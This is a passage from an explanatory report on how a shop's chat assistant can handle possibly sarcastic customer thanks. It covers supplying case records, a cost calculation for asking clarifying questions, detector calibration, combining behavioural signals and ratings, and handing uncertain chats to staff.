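### Telling the assistant what has happened

The gains above were measured on tweets, forum posts, headlines, sitcom lines and short stories, not on customer conversations. The argument for changing the service around the model rests mostly on reasoning, with some support from experiments on other material.

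The most promising change is to give the assistant the state of the case along with the customer's message, such as that the refund is unpaid, this is the third request, and the last answer was a menu. People and models both read irony less accurately without context, and in the earlier calculation, knowing about the menus raised the probability of sarcasm from 3 to 53 percent. A few facts from the shop's records may work better than a long log. When Saito and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the answer each user was reacting to, it became worse at spotting dissatisfaction.

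The record can also remove the need to decide whether a customer's thanks are sarcastic. If it shows an unpaid refund, the assistant can reply, "Your refund hasn't gone through yet. I'm starting it now." That reply is right whether the customer is being sarcastic, is only being polite, or wrongly believes that the menu worked. It also avoids an awkward apology to someone who meant the thanks.

A shop's records don't always show whether a customer is being sarcastic. If a customer asks how to descale a kettle, for example, the shop has no record of whether the advice helped, so the assistant has to guess or ask.

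### When a question is worth asking

When a message might be sarcastic, the assistant can ask a neutral question such as "Did that solve it?" The answer shows whether the customer's problem is fixed, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether the message was sarcastic. Asking "Were you being sarcastic?" would get the same information but might annoy the customer either way.

Whether to ask depends on the probability of sarcasm, p, and on three costs. Suppose that closing the case of a sarcastic customer costs the shop 20 units, that apologizing to a happy customer and passing the chat to staff costs 4, and that asking costs 1. Suppose also that the answer always settles the matter. The expected costs are:

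- treat the message as thanks: 20 × p
- treat it as a complaint: 4 × (1 − p)
- ask: 1

Asking is cheaper than treating the message as thanks when p is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. It is cheaper than treating it as a complaint when p is below 1 − 1 ÷ 4, or 75 percent. In general, asking is worthwhile when

cost of asking ÷ cost of missed sarcasm < p < 1 − cost of asking ÷ cost of a false alarm

The table applies the example costs to the probabilities from the earlier refund calculation.

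| Prior that the answers were useless | Probability of sarcasm | Treat as thanks | Treat as complaint | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 0.6 | 3.9 | 1 | Treat as thanks |
| 0.5 | 11% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 93% | 18.6 | 0.3 | 1 | Treat as complaint |

The weak point in asking customers is the assumption that they will answer. Suppose that some sarcastic customers leave when they see the question and the shop then closes their cases. At a 53 percent probability of sarcasm, asking is better than treating the message as a complaint only if fewer than about 8 percent of them leave. The real share is probably higher, since in Hong and colleagues' sample more than 83 percent of conversations ended after the assistant had handled a complaint badly. The shop should therefore keep the case open when nobody answers. An assistant that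 asks after every message will also soon irritate satisfied customers.

The calculation needs a calibrated probability, meaning that if a detector gives 50 percent to a group of messages, about half of them should be sarcastic. Detectors' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and the intention score published with the discrepancy formula came with a warning that it is not a calibrated probability. A shop can check its own detector against a few hundred labeled chats and adjust the probabilities before using them.

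### Behavior, ratings and staff

When a shop compiles a satisfaction report, it is too late to ask customers what they meant, but the shop can combine their words with what they did. The most useful sign of dissatisfaction is probably a repeated request, which Hong and colleagues found to be far more common than an open complaint.

Suppose that 10 percent of thank-yous are sarcastic and that a detector has the error rates of the trained Llama model. A flagged thank-you then has a 37 percent chance of being sarcastic. Suppose also that 80 percent of sarcastic thank-yous and 10 percent of sincere ones follow a repeated request. If the two signs are independent, a flagged thank-you after a repeated request has an 82 percent chance of being sarcastic:

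odds = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.83 ÷ 0.16) × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 4.6 to 1

The true figure would be lower, because a detector that reads the conversation already uses the repetition as evidence. A third sign, whether the shop paid the refund, would help to avoid labeling customers as sarcastic when their repeated request finally succeeded.

Ratings can provide a check. A thank-you followed by a thumbs-down is sarcasm, politeness or an accidental click, and the share of rated thank-yous that get a thumbs-down gives a rough idea of how many come from unhappy customers. But few customers leave ratings, and those who do may not be typical. If 2 percent leave one, the shop needs about 5,000 thank-yous to get 100 with ratings.

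In a live chat, the shop can send the remaining uncertain cases to staff, such as customers who don't answer the question and whose records don't show what they meant. If it sent every flagged message instead, staff would get 226 of every 1,000 chats with the trained detector and 540 with the untrained one, most of them from happy customers. Staff will misread some messages too, but they can check the order history and phone the customer.

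Given McGraw's finding about humorous complaints, a note accompanying the chat that reads "customer is being sarcastic" could push the case down the queue. A note reading "Refund unpaid after three requests" is more likely to get the customer the money.
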